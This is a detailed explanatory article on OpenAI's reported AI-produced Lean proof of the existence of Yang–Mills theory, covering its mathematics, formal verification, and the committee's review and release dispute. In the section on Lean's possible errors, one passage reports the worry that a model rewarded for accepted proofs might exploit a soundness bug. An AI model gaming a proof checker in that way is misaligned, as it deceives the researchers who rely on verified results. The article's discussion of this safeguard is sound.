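Minus the logarithm of this integral is a constant plus approximately $sF^2/12$. The integral therefore adds a multiple of $F^2$ to the action, which amounts to changing the coupling.

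In four dimensions, the classical background does not change the coupling when the spacing doubles. Each coarse cell contains 16 fine cells. The curvature in units of the fine spacing is a quarter of its value in units of the coarse spacing, so its square is a sixteenth as large, and the 16 fine cells together contribute the same term as the coarse cell. The entire change in $1/g^2$ therefore comes from the fluctuations.

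### Keeping the corrections under control

After many such steps, the action contains much more than the squared curvature. Where the fields are small, Balaban's effective weight for a field $V$ on the coarse lattice has the schematic form

$$\rho_k(V)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{g_k^2}\,\mathcal A(U_k)+\sum_X E_k(X,V)\right).$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps taken and $g_k$ is the coupling after them. $U_k$ is the background field, which has the least action of all fields on the original lattice with averages $V$. $\mathcal A$ is Wilson's action without its factor of $1/g^2$. The sum runs over connected groups $X$ of blocks, and $E_k(X,V)$ collects the corrections that depend on the field in $X$.

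The estimate that carries the small-field part of the argument is

$$|E_k(X,V)|\le C e^{-\kappa|X|},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of blocks in $X$. The constants $C$ and $\kappa$ must not depend on $k$ or on the original spacing. The exponential factor has the same origin as the factor of 5.8 in the chain. A correction that involves many blocks at once requires fluctuations to carry an influence across all of them, and fixing the averages makes that influence fade.

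The decay must outweigh the growth in the number of possible shapes. Each block in four dimensions has eight neighbours, and at most $(8e)^n\approx 22^n$ connected groups of $n$ blocks contain a given block. The sum converges if each additional block shrinks the terms by a factor of more than 22, that is, if $\kappa$ exceeds about 3.1. The chain's factor of 5.8 would be too small, but the blocks can be grouped into larger cubes. At the same rate, crossing a cube three blocks wide gives a factor of $5.8^3$, or almost 200.

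Balaban devoted one or more papers to each ingredient. Going by their titles in the bibliography of *On the Leading Order Term of the Lattice Yang-Mills Free Energy* (2025), the topics include averaging operations, propagators (which describe how an influence spreads), the variational problem for background fields, and small-field effective actions in four dimensions.

#### Large fields on very fine lattices

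The second main estimate concerns places where the field is too large for this expansion. A plaquette that crosses Balaban's threshold has a weight of at most $e^{-p^2}$, with $p=(\ln(1/g^2))^2$ in the earlier example. This weight is tiny, but a fine lattice has an enormous number of places where such a plaquette could occur.

In the SU(3) theory, $g^2\approx0.094$ after 100 halvings of the spacing, so $p^2\approx31$ and the weight is about $3\times10^{-14}$. A cube with sides of one original spacing then contains $16^{100}\approx10^{120}$ small cells, and the estimate allows about $10^{107}$ large-field cells in that cube. Further halvings make this number even larger, because in four dimensions the coupling falls too slowly for the decrease in the weight to offset the growth in the number of cells.

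Balaban removed large-field regions once they had become small compared with the current lattice. Each averaging step halves the size of a region in lattice units. When the region fits well inside a block, one can integrate over all possible values of the field there and express the result in terms of the smooth field outside. Gauge symmetry and the symmetries of the lattice allow only two terms that do not shrink in later steps, a constant and a multiple of the squared curvature. The constant changes the energy density of empty space, which cancels in averages. The other term makes a very small correction to the coupling. Balaban called this procedure the R operation, and it is the subject of his two papers on large-field renormalization.

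Gauge symmetry forbids a mass term proportional to $A^2$, which would otherwise grow fourfold each time the spacing doubles and soon dominate the action.

### The continuum limit

To show that the effective action converges, and does not merely stay bounded, one has to compare two lattices directly.

A simple model contains the main idea. Let $g_k^2$ follow the one-loop formula, and let a single number $r_k$ stand for all the corrections that the lattice introduces. Such corrections shrink by a factor of four when the spacing doubles, while the interaction produces new ones:

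$$r_{k+1}=\tfrac14 r_k+g_k^2 .$$

Suppose that one lattice needs $K$ doublings to reach a spacing of 1, and begins with $r=0$. A lattice with half its spacing needs one more doubling. Choose the starting couplings so that both lattices end with the same $g^2$. After its first step, the finer lattice has the same spacing and coupling as the other one, but its $r$ is equal to $g^2$ at the start instead of zero. From then on both follow the same rule, so the difference shrinks fourfold at each step. By the end it is

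$$\frac{g^2}{4^K}.$$

If the final $g^2$ is 1 and $K$ is 10, the finer lattice starts with $g^2\approx0.49$, and the final difference is about $5\times10^{-7}$. Halving the spacing again changes the result by roughly a quarter of that. The changes form a convergent series, so the results approach a limit.

The real problem has infinitely many corrections in place of $r$, and they affect the coupling in turn, so the rule for choosing the starting coupling must account for them. The coefficients of the sources also change at each step, by a fraction proportional to $g^2$, which behaves like $1/k$ at $k$ steps before the final lattice. These changes add up without limit, so an observable must be multiplied by a factor that depends on the lattice spacing before its correlations can converge.

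Bringmann and colleagues do not mention whether OpenAI's proof compares spacings directly or relies on compactness.

### Reaching infinite volume

The construction also has to extend the theory from a finite box to infinite volume. The infinite-volume limit may not be unique, as one would expect if it came from a compactness argument.

The trace of a matrix in SU($N$) has absolute value at most $N$, so by compactness there is a sequence of growing boxes along which the averages of all smoothed loops converge. If a property holds in every box and can be written as an equation or inequality between averages, it also holds in the limit. Reflection positivity and symmetry under shifts are two such properties.

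The hard part is showing that the limit still looks like Yang–Mills theory at short distances. In principle, effects at large distances, where the coupling is strong, could also make large fields common at short distances.

Reflection positivity provides a known way to rule this out without understanding the strongly coupled region. Let $F$ be a quantity that depends only on the field in one small box, and let $\theta F$ be its mirror image in the box next door. Since $\langle(\theta F)G\rangle$ is an inner product, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

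$$|\langle F\rangle|\le\langle(\theta F)\,F\rangle^{1/2}.$$

The right-hand side contains two copies of $F$. Reflecting both in the next plane gives four copies and the power ¼. On a torus divided into $n$ small boxes, with a power of two along each side, one can continue until every box has a copy:

$$|\langle F\rangle|\le\langle F_1F_2\cdots F_n\rangle^{1/n}.$$

Mathematicians call this a chessboard estimate.

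Let $F$ be 1 if the field in the box is large and 0 if it is not. Its average is then the probability $P$ of a large field in that box, and the average on the right is the probability that the field is large in all $n$ boxes at once. This second probability is a ratio of two integrals. The numerator includes only fields that are large everywhere, and is at most $e^{cn}e^{-p^2n}$ for some constant $c$. The denominator is the full integral $Z$, which is at least $e^{-cn}$. So

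$$P\le\left(\frac{e^{cn}e^{-p^2n}}{e^{-cn}}\right)^{1/n}=e^{2c-p^2}.$$

The number of boxes cancels, so the bound is the same on a torus of any size. If $c$ were 5 and $p^2$ were 31, for example, the probability would be below one in a billion. The crude bounds with $e^{cV}$ are enough for this argument, although they were useless for a source at one point.

Estimates of this kind could explain how a proof might reach infinite volume without proving the mass gap, which Jaffe and Witten expected to be proved first. They give no information about how correlations decay across many boxes, so they cannot show that there is a gap or that all sequences of boxes lead to the same limit. The committee's statements of 3 and 25 November do not mention whether OpenAI's proof uses such estimates.

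Clustering makes the vacuum unique within a theory, which is separate from whether the limit is unique. If a limit mixes several vacuums, one can usually split it into theories with one vacuum each. In the strongly coupled $\varphi^4$ theory in two dimensions, for example, the average over both signs of the field is such a mixture, and each sign on its own satisfies clustering.

### Rotations and reflections

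The proof must also recover the rotations that the lattice breaks. A free field shows how quickly they return. On a lattice of spacing $a$, a wave with momentum components $p_\mu$ has, in place of $p^2$,

$$\frac{2}{a^2}\sum_\mu(1-\cos ap_\mu)= p^2-\frac{a^2}{12}\sum_\mu p_\mu^4+\cdots .$$

The second term depends on direction. The sum $\sum_\mu p_\mu^4$ is $p^4$ for a wave along one axis and $p^4/4$ for a wave along the main diagonal, so the term differs by $a^2p^4/16$ between the two directions. This difference is about 0.06% of $p^2$ when $ap=0.1$, and halving the spacing $a$ for the same wave divides it by four.

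The symmetries of the lattice prevent fluctuations in an interacting theory from turning this small asymmetry into one that survives as $a \to 0$. Quarter-turns map any plane in which a plaquette can lie to any other, so the squared curvature has the same coefficient in every plane, and the sum over planes is symmetric under every rotation. Any gauge-invariant term that distinguishes directions contains at least two more derivatives or an extra factor of the curvature, so it shrinks like $a^2$. If the spacing in time differed from the spacing in space, the squared curvature would have two coefficients, and restoring the symmetry would require tuning one against the other.

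The box also breaks rotational symmetry. If there is only one infinite-volume limit, a tilted box must lead to the same theory as an upright one, so rotational symmetry follows. OpenAI's proof cannot use this argument because it does not establish that the limit is unique. Averaging one limit over all tilts would restore the symmetry but could damage other properties. A lattice theory has reflection positivity only for certain mirrors, such as those at right angles to the axes, and an average over tilted versions would not inherit it. The average might also mix several vacuums. A proof of all the axioms must therefore obtain rotational symmetry in infinite volume another way.

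Reflection positivity is easier to prove, because it passes to any limit of the original lattice averages. The only difficulty is that smoothing a field spreads it over a region, so an observable built from it may extend across the mirror plane and no longer belong to one side. The smoothing must therefore stay within a bounded region, and the observables must lie far enough from the plane to remain on one side after smoothing.

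### Showing that the theory interacts

The last step is to show that the limit is not free. Averaging in blocks is well suited to this, because one can stop at any distance. To study the correlation between two points separated by $|x|$, average until the lattice spacing is close to $|x|$. The effective coupling $g(|x|)$ is small if the distance is short, so the lowest-order calculation should be accurate. For the squared curvature $O$, with its average subtracted, the estimate to prove has the form

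$$|x|^8\,\langle O(x)O(0)\rangle=B\,g(|x|)^4\,(1+\epsilon),\qquad |\epsilon|\le M\,g(|x|)^2 ,$$

where $B$ is a known positive constant and $M$ is a constant from the error bounds.

The argument works even if the constant $M$ is very large. Suppose a proof gives $M=1000$. For SU(3), the one-loop formula gives $g^2\approx3.12/m$ at a distance of $10^{-m}$ in units of $1/\Lambda$. The error is below 1% once $m$ is at least 312,000. No experiment could reach such a short distance, but a continuum theory is defined there, and the estimate is accurate enough to show that the theory differs from a free one as asymptotic freedom predicts. A generalized free field could have the same correlation function, so the proof also needs similar estimates for correlation functions of three or more points.

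Since the submission passed the stronger tests that Douglas and colleagues devised, the construction established more than OpenAI's first theorem recorded.

### The debt to earlier work

Douglas and colleagues also found that the submission does not properly credit "the earlier work on which the construction rests". They do not name the works in their statement, which includes no reply from OpenAI.

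The published accounts identify only Balaban's papers as a basis for the proof. Bringmann and colleagues wrote their footnote before the proof was public and cited OpenAI's announcement as its source, so OpenAI apparently acknowledged Balaban when it announced the result. The committee's complaint could be that the submission credits him too vaguely, that it omits others, or both. A reader could not tell from a general acknowledgement which of the proof's thousands of estimates come from which paper.

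OpenAI's proof probably did not draw on Sussman and Alpöge's attempt. According to 4gravitons, OpenAI's rough timeline puts its result before Sussman and Alpöge posted their unfinished work online.

It is also hard to tell which ideas are new. OpenAI's model must have either found the steps that Balaban left undone or assembled them from other sources. Many of the tools already existed, including chessboard estimates and the reflection positivity of Wilson's lattice theory, which both date from the 1970s. The proof might be mainly a very long combination of known methods, or it might contain a new idea that makes them work together. On 12 November SecurityLab reported that nobody could fully understand the proof.

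The Lean version helps with the old worry about whether Balaban's arguments fit together. A Lean proof must include a proof of each result it uses or list that result as an assumption, whereas a paper can just cite an earlier theorem. Any of Balaban's estimates that OpenAI's model proved in Lean now has a complete, computer-checked proof. Douglas and colleagues said on 3 November that they were also checking whether the formal proof matched the informal one, which matters for anyone who hopes to learn the argument from the informal proof.

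## What the formal theorem says and how the committee tested it

According to SecurityLab, OpenAI says its model wrote the original Yang–Mills proof in September 2026 and finished the formal check in October. A computer can check the validity of the proof from the Lean code, but the committee had to determine whether the theorem is about Yang–Mills theory.

### What Lean checks

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement, written in terms of precise definitions, and a proof, which is code that shows how the statement follows from Lean's axioms. A small program called the kernel checks every step of every proof by the same rules. It accepts a valid proof even if nobody understands it, and rejects an argument that depends on a wrong sign. The three October manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code.

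But the kernel cannot compare a statement with what its author had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the Xena Project, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a,b,c,n \text{ with } n\ge 3,\qquad a^n+b^n\neq c^n .$$

Lean compiles this without errors, but the statement is false. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so $a=b=c=0$ and $n=3$ is a counterexample, and the kernel will reject any attempted proof. Accidentally stating something easier than the intended theorem does more harm, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

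Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about Lean code, especially when an AI model wrote it. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4.

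Comparing the two can take a lot of work, because a Lean statement depends on every definition behind it. Experts have carefully checked the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main math library, but Mathlib lacks many specialized ones. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needs more than 10,000 additional lines. The AI company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

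He considers the proof the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. If one of the groups were defined incorrectly, the list would probably be incomplete, so the statement would be false and could not be proved. This reasoning helps much less for Yang–Mills theory, because the claim there is that something exists, and leaving out a condition makes such a claim easier to prove.

### Running the code and tracing its assumptions

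Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, which for a large project takes a powerful computer. Anthropic asked him to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines. He put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His computer quickly ran out of memory, and he told the company he could not make claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

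Lean code can compile without containing a complete proof, because a programmer can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof or add the missing result as a new axiom. The command `#print axioms` reveals both by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements of the prize problems, accepts a solution only if it uses nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. These are principles that mathematicians use routinely. They make two statements equal if each implies the other, allow an element to be chosen from any non-empty collection, and allow equivalent objects to be treated as a single object.

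A theorem that uses only these axioms may still depend on unproved assumptions. The Lean project *seiberg-witten* formalizes Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten's solution of a supersymmetric relative of Yang–Mills theory. The solution has no rigorous proof, because it presupposes that the theory has been constructed. The project therefore includes the physical assumptions, labelled H0 to H7, as hypotheses in its theorems and proves that the solution follows from them. `#print axioms` does not list hypotheses, so a reader has to look for them in the theorem's statement.

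Lean itself may also contain errors. It has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can allow a proof of a false statement. Sceptics point out that there may be more, and that an AI model rewarded for producing accepted proofs might exploit one. Checking the proof again with separate software reduces this risk. Comparator, a tool for this purpose, became available in June 2026. According to Lean's website, it runs a proof in a sandbox, exports it and checks it again independently.

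### Earlier Lean work on quantum fields

A formal theorem that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists needs Lean definitions of a quantum field theory and a gauge theory. Two projects from the first half of 2026 supplied parts of these definitions, though OpenAI's model may have written its own.

#### The free field

In March, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues published their Lean proof that a free field with mass satisfies the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms in four dimensions. They wrote it with the help of AI coding assistants, to show that existing tools could turn a long argument in mathematical physics into a computer-checked proof. They used Glimm and Jaffe's version of the axioms, which combines all the correlation functions into one quantity. For a free field $\varphi$ it is

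$$\big\langle e^{i\varphi(f)}\big\rangle=\exp\left(-\tfrac12\iint f(x)\,C(x,y)\,f(y)\,dx\,dy\right),$$

where $C$ is the two-point function and $\varphi(f)$ is the integral of the field weighted by a smooth function $f$. Expanding both sides in powers of $f$ gives every correlation function.

Reflection positivity is a good example of what such a proof involves. Take a single wave in the field, with energy $\omega$. Its values at times $s$ and $t$ have the correlation $e^{-\omega|t-s|}/2\omega$. Let $F$ be a combination of its values at several positive times $t_i$, with coefficients $c_i$. Reflecting one copy of $F$ changes the separation between $t_i$ and $t_j$ to $t_i+t_j$, so

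$$\langle(\theta F)F\rangle=\frac{1}{2\omega}\sum_{i,j}\bar c_i\,c_j\,e^{-\omega(t_i+t_j)}=\frac{1}{2\omega}\Big|\sum_i c_i\,e^{-\omega t_i}\Big|^2\ge0 .$$

This works because the exponential splits into one factor for each time, which turns the double sum into a square. Many other functions fail the test. For a correlation function $C(t)$, reflection positivity at times 1 and 2 requires $C(2)\,C(4)\ge C(3)^2$. With $C(t)=e^{-\omega t}$ the two sides are equal. With $C(t)=e^{-t^2}$ the left side is $e^{-20}$, which is smaller than the right side, $e^{-18}$, so no quantum theory can have this correlation function.

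The first release of the proof assumed three known results. The first was Minlos' theorem, which turns a formula like the one above into a probability distribution over fields. The second was a technical property that Minlos' theorem requires of the functions $f$, and the third was Goursat's theorem, a basic result about complex functions. The team and other contributors have since proved these results or removed the need for them, so the proof now relies only on Lean and Mathlib.

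Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, doubted that this approach could reach Yang–Mills theory. In *Formalization of QFT?* (2026), he objected that it had produced interacting theories only in two and three dimensions, and that proofs now showed it could give only free theories in four or more. He saw no sign of progress in the fifty-year effort to construct Yang–Mills theory and thought it needed very different ideas. But the proofs he mentioned are about scalar fields, which lack asymptotic freedom, and OpenAI's proof builds partly on that effort.

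#### The lattice theory

Reservoir's *lgt* defines Wilson's lattice theory in Lean. Its proof of a mass gap at strong coupling contains no `sorry` and adds no axioms. The proof uses a method named after Roland Dobrushin, which measures how much changing one link can affect the probabilities for another.

In four dimensions each link belongs to six plaquettes, and each of these has three other links, so a link has 18 neighbours that affect it directly. If their influences on it add up to at most ½, an influence that has to travel $r$ steps is at most about $2^{-r}$, or one in a thousand after ten steps, however large the lattice is. At weak coupling, neighbouring links constrain one another so strongly that the influences add up to more than 1, and the method gives no bound.

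### How a statement about Yang–Mills theory can be too weak

*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* includes a statement of the Yang–Mills problem, but a review in September 2026 found that it does not describe Yang–Mills theory. The statement treats the gauge field and its curvature as separate data, with no equation relating them. It includes the gauge group's directions but no rule for how they fail to commute. The group that should represent the symmetries of special relativity can be any group, and it has no connection with the energy operator. As a result, a two-dimensional toy model satisfies the existence statement.

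Without such connections, the terms of quantum theory guarantee very little. For example, a system with only two energy levels, 0 and 1, has a Hilbert space, a Hamiltonian, a unique vacuum and a gap of 1, but it contains no field.

Until that September, the same statement was also impossible to prove, because its condition for a unique vacuum contradicted itself and no theory could satisfy it. An attempt to prove the statement would expose this kind of error, since the attempt must fail, whereas the missing connections between the field, the group and the Hamiltonian would only have made a proof easier.

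A theorem about all objects of some kind can also be trivially true if its conditions are too strict. Buzzard showed that the collection's version of the Hodge conjecture was true for this reason. The conjecture is about certain geometric shapes, and the code defined them so restrictively that none contained any points, which left nothing to prove. A Yang–Mills theorem that covers every gauge group could fail in the same way. If its definition of a gauge group accidentally excluded every group, the theorem would be true without anyone constructing a theory.

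A statement can be too weak even when all its parts are correct. In the Navier–Stokes problem, a solver can prove either statement A (every flow in infinite space without a force stays smooth) or statement C (some flow, possibly with a force, breaks down), but the combined statement "A or C" is true however fluids behave. If A is false, some flow without a force breaks down, and this flow proves C with a force of zero. (A rescaling takes care of different viscosities.) The collection's maintainers removed a combined target of this kind in June, but it returned in July and they removed it again in September.

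They now keep such findings as Lean proofs. Each proof shows how to exploit a defective statement and should stop compiling once someone repairs it.

#### Starting from the right lattice theory

Starting from Wilson's lattice might avoid these problems, because the gauge group and curvature would be present from the beginning. The theorem could then be that, for every compact simple gauge group, there are lattice spacings that shrink to zero, and a coupling for each spacing, such that Wilson's averages converge to correlation functions that satisfy the axioms.

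This sounds like the theorem that physicists wanted, but one can satisfy it by keeping the coupling fixed at a strong value, which makes the fields at distinct points independent in the limit. If $F$ depends only on fields at positive times, its mirror image is then independent of it, and

$$\langle(\theta F)\,F\rangle=|\langle F\rangle|^2 .$$

If we subtract the average of $F$ from $F$, the right-hand side becomes zero, so the difference is a vector of length zero. Every state is therefore a multiple of the vacuum. The theory satisfies the axioms but contains no particles or energy.

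Even if the theorem also requires states other than the vacuum, a theory without interactions could satisfy it. If the coupling goes to zero too quickly as the lattice spacing shrinks, the SU(3) theory should approach eight independent copies of electromagnetism without charges, which has plenty of states. Requiring non-Gaussian correlation functions would not exclude this limit, because it contains squares of free fields, whose correlations are non-Gaussian. The theorem needs a condition that depends on the interaction, such as the logarithmic decrease that asymptotic freedom predicts for the correlations of the squared curvature.

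### The check of 3 to 10 November

On 3 November Douglas and colleagues reported that they were concentrating on the Lean proof for the pure theory, checking whether its definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, which is Buzzard's opening question. They expected to finish soon and promised a full day's notice before any release. Lausson reports that they announced the release on 9 November, a day before the first files appeared.

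#### The original theorem and the stronger tests

OpenAI had offered one formal theorem as the test of its claim. Douglas and colleagues found it "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. Their statement of 25 November does not quote the theorem or name the missing condition. The wording suggests that the theorem established a quantum field theory, but that other theories might satisfy the same conditions. The lattice examples show how that can happen even if every definition is right.

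The committee then formulated stronger tests of its own, which it considered sufficient to identify the theory. These were probably further theorems for the construction to satisfy, since the committee also describes OpenAI's theorem as a test. The statement of 25 November does not list them, and their strength depends on what they checked. A test that excluded only the empty theory would be much weaker than one that compared the correlation functions with the predictions of asymptotic freedom.

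If OpenAI's theorem only asserted that a suitable theory exists, the committee could not have derived a stronger result from the theorem alone. Suppose someone proves that there is a whole number greater than 5, and the proof uses the number 7. The theorem does not imply that the number is odd. To show that, one has to take the 7 from the proof and prove that it is odd. Similarly, a stronger test of OpenAI's result has to use the particular correlation functions that the code constructs. The submission passed this test, so the theory OpenAI's model had constructed satisfied a stronger result than the theorem OpenAI chose to present.

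The committee designed its tests after receiving the proof, so it could have chosen tests the proof was likely to pass. Outsiders have an independent standard in the official criteria, which Jaffe helped write 26 years earlier. The Lean proofs are public, so other experts can compare them with those criteria and propose harder tests.

#### The verdict

On 10 November, the committee said it was satisfied with the proof for the pure theory. SecurityLab reports that the committee concluded the model had rigorously constructed quantum Yang–Mills theory in four-dimensional space-time. The physicists had checked the statements, the dependencies and whether the code worked. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that their approval applied to the Lean version. The written proof was still unreleased on 12 November, so outsiders could not yet compare the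 two versions.

The dependencies presumably include the axioms. If the code had added one of Balaban's unfinished steps as an axiom, for example, the proof would have assumed part of what it was supposed to show. Neither SecurityLab nor the committee's statement of 25 November lists the axioms or gives the size of the code. Anyone who can compile the public files can find the axioms with `#print axioms`.

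SecurityLab also reports that the physicists used OpenAI's Astra model to study the code and admitted that they still did not fully understand it. This does not affect the proof's validity, because the kernel does not rely on Astra's explanations. But if Astra explained a definition incorrectly and the physicists accepted the explanation, they could have approved the wrong statement. The stronger tests provide some protection, because a theory built on a wrong definition would probably fail at least one of them.

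Nobody appears to have published a mathematical objection to the theorem or a complete outside check of it by early December.

On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, acknowledged that it wrote its rules when formal verification was far less developed. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) discusses the proofs about the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations, but not the Yang–Mills result. The institute stands by the principles behind its rules, which require both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, though Lean can help only with correctness.

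## The dispute over holding the proof back for review

OpenAI announced the Yang–Mills result on 26 October without publishing the proof, and let Gross's committee decide when other researchers could see it. According to Lausson's *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* (2026), only the committee's five members were allowed to read it at that point. The committee released the Lean proof for the pure theory fifteen days later, and the rest of the material fifteen days after that. Many mathematicians and physicists objected that a company should not announce a result and then choose who may examine it. The committee replied that it had a duty to check the claim before passing it on.

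### The five physicists

OpenAI approached Gross, who put together the rest of the group. 4gravitons interprets the choice of Gross as an attempt to win the approval of someone many theoretical physicists consider a pillar of their field. Gross helped discover asymptotic freedom, the main reason to expect a continuum limit, and is one of the founders of string theory, but he is not known for rigorous constructions of quantum field theories.

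Jaffe is known for his work with Glimm, with whom he did much of the early research on interacting quantum field theories in two and three dimensions. He also wrote the official description of the prize problem with Witten. He knew Balaban's methods at first hand because the two had written papers together in the 1980s.

Douglas has tracked progress on the problem for twenty years, and 4gravitons credits him with trying to interest more people in such problems. In March 2026 he and his colleagues had published their Lean proof about the free field. That project involved translating physicists' definitions into code, and the committee now had to check a similar translation.

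4gravitons describes the other two members, Klebanov and Nekrasov, as mathematically skilled physicists, but knows of no direct connection between them and the existence problem. Klebanov has worked on the relation between gauge theories and string theory, and Nekrasov on exact calculations in supersymmetric versions of Yang–Mills theory.

These five were well qualified to decide whether a theorem is about Yang–Mills theory, but less obviously suited to reading more than a thousand pages of estimates. Jaffe was the only one from constructive field theory, and none came from the younger community that works on stochastic quantization. The committee later said it would recruit more experts.

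### Statements, rules and releases

The committee's plans changed several times in a month. KITP introduced the committee as a scientific collaboration to interpret an AI result. In its first statement, the committee said it was responsible for checking such an important claim carefully before distributing it.

OpenAI's announcement suggested a longer wait. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, quotes the company as saying that the physicists had decided "to hold off on releasing the AI-produced artifacts" and would write up the result themselves. Under that plan, other researchers would have read the committee's explanation before the model's proof, and explaining such a long argument could have taken many months.

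By 3 November, Douglas and colleagues had a much less restrictive plan. They intended to release the Lean proof as soon as they had checked it, which they hoped would be the following week. They promised periodic updates and attached a list of their rules and procedures. Two days later, Lausson reported that the group was under pressure from mathematicians and that the prose version would not come out until after the Lean release.

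The committee's statements of 3 and 25 November describe how it works:

- It reviews both the correctness of a proof and whether the proof gives fair credit to earlier work.
- It tries to follow a policy that it could apply to anyone, not only to OpenAI.
- It announces any release of AI-produced material a full day in advance.
- It labels material that it has not yet reviewed as unassessed, and lists the problems it already knows about.
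- It publishes its assessment of every submission that it decides to review.

The table shows what other researchers could read at each stage.

| Date | What happened | Available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI announced the result | The announcement |
| 3 November | The committee said it hoped to release the Lean proof the following week | The announcement |
| 9 November | The committee gave notice of a release | The announcement |
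| 10 November | The committee approved the proof for the pure theory and began posting files | The Lean proof for the pure theory |
| 25 November | The committee posted everything else it had received from OpenAI | All the material in the committee's possession |

The 10 November release followed the rule requiring a day's notice. On 25 November the committee announced that it was releasing the remaining files that day, and it did not mention any earlier notice in its statement.

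### The case for immediate release

The most detailed criticism came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which, according to Woit's *A Modest Proposal* (2026), was formed to advise OpenAI on what to do with its claims to have solved major mathematical problems. In an earlier statement on releasing AI-generated mathematics responsibly, the group had asked companies to disclose how they obtain their results.

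On 25 October, a day before OpenAI's announcement, AGMAI advised AI companies against giving selected people early access. ITHome's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese report based on interviews by The Verge, gives the reasons. AGMAI considered such access unnecessary and thought that companies would be using the prestige of the researchers they chose. It also warned of unequal access, biased selection and unjustified delays. Instead, it wanted companies to post results on a preprint server, with the formal proofs and an explanation of how they chose the problems, and to provide money and other support for the work of understanding the results.

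After OpenAI announced the physics result, AGMAI called on it to publish both the prose and the Lean proof immediately. The group said that it respected the scientists OpenAI had invited, but that the work of understanding a result should happen in the open. It pointed out that OpenAI had said the delay was needed to finish the Lean proof. OpenAI now said that proof was finished, so AGMAI saw no scientific reason to wait longer.

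#### A claim that nobody could inspect

Most of the experts The Verge interviewed approved of consulting outside researchers, but thought that anyone who announces a result should let everybody check it. Mathematicians normally accept a theorem because they have followed the proof themselves or can question someone who has. Until 10 November, the public could not check OpenAI's proof for mistakes or learn from it.

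Outsiders did not know exactly what OpenAI was claiming, because they could not see the formal theorem. OpenAI or the committee could have published the theorem and its definitions on the first day and held back only the proof during review. Specialists could then have begun discussing whether it was the right theorem, which the committee regarded as the hard question.

Because the proof was being held back, Bringmann and colleagues could cite only OpenAI's announcement for the four-dimensional result on 3 November. On 6 November 4gravitons was still unsure whether specialists would accept OpenAI's approach, because the problem had long seemed partly a matter of persuading people that a particular approach was right.

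#### The choice of reviewers

Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Verge that it was very bad for OpenAI to choose the experts itself. He argued that large AI companies already have enough influence and should not decide who takes part in scientific work. He first suggested a selection process, but admitted that it would probably pick leading scientists anyway. He then asked why OpenAI could not publish the proof and appoint a group to explain it at the same time, which would give everyone access and still show that the company wanted people to understand the result.

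Constantin Kogler of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton preferred three results at once to the hundreds that OpenAI had released earlier in October. But he saw no justification for letting only a few well-known scientists read the proof at first.

OpenAI accepted part of this criticism in advance. Pearl quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that choosing the first shepherds "creates asymmetry of information" and influences who becomes involved. OpenAI also said it did not want academic credit for its models' discoveries. This weakens the case for secrecy, because researchers usually keep an unfinished proof private so that nobody else can complete it and take the credit.

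#### Researchers working on the same problem

The delay was particularly awkward for people trying to construct the theory themselves, such as Sussman and Alpöge. They could not find out whether OpenAI's theorem covered their cases or used their method, or which parts of the problem were still worth pursuing. They could carry on and risk spending months repeating finished work, or stop based only on an announcement.

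Secrecy also made priority harder to settle. If another group had posted a complete proof on 5 November, OpenAI would have had the earlier announcement, but only the five committee members could have compared the two proofs. Outsiders had found the September dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof just as hard to settle.

Brendan Hassett, a mathematician at Brown University, gave a more practical reason for openness. He argued that researchers who need the new AI tools would learn to use them sooner if several groups around the world could study the results.

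Some doubted that a better release policy would solve the problem. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University expected every option to upset somebody, so he thought the aim should be to find the least controversial one. Xiaoyu He, a mathematician at Georgia Tech, considered the argument about publication superficial. In his view, OpenAI was making a show of responsibility while avoiding the main issue, that AI was rapidly solving fundamental problems without human researchers and producing proofs that were hard to read and check.

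### The committee's case

Douglas and colleagues defended the delay in their statement of 25 November. They accepted that both sides had good arguments and said the decision was a judgment call.

Since OpenAI had approached the committee members unasked, they wanted to treat its proof like a claim from anybody else. If an unknown author sent a physicist a thousand-page solution to a famous problem, a careful recipient would examine it before circulating it, because other people might take its circulation as a sign of approval. This risk was considerable because the committee included a Nobel laureate and an author of the official problem description. Making an exception for OpenAI would have given a large company a privilege that an unknown author does not have.

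They also thought the review was justified because it had exposed the weakness of OpenAI's original theorem and the missing credit to earlier work. The committee therefore favours holding such material for a short, fixed period, so that it can be published with an explanation of what it does and does not establish.

The committee compared holding the proof back for review with how the preprint server arXiv works, where moderators hold papers for a few days while they examine them. It argued that its own questions were harder than the moderators' and needed more time.

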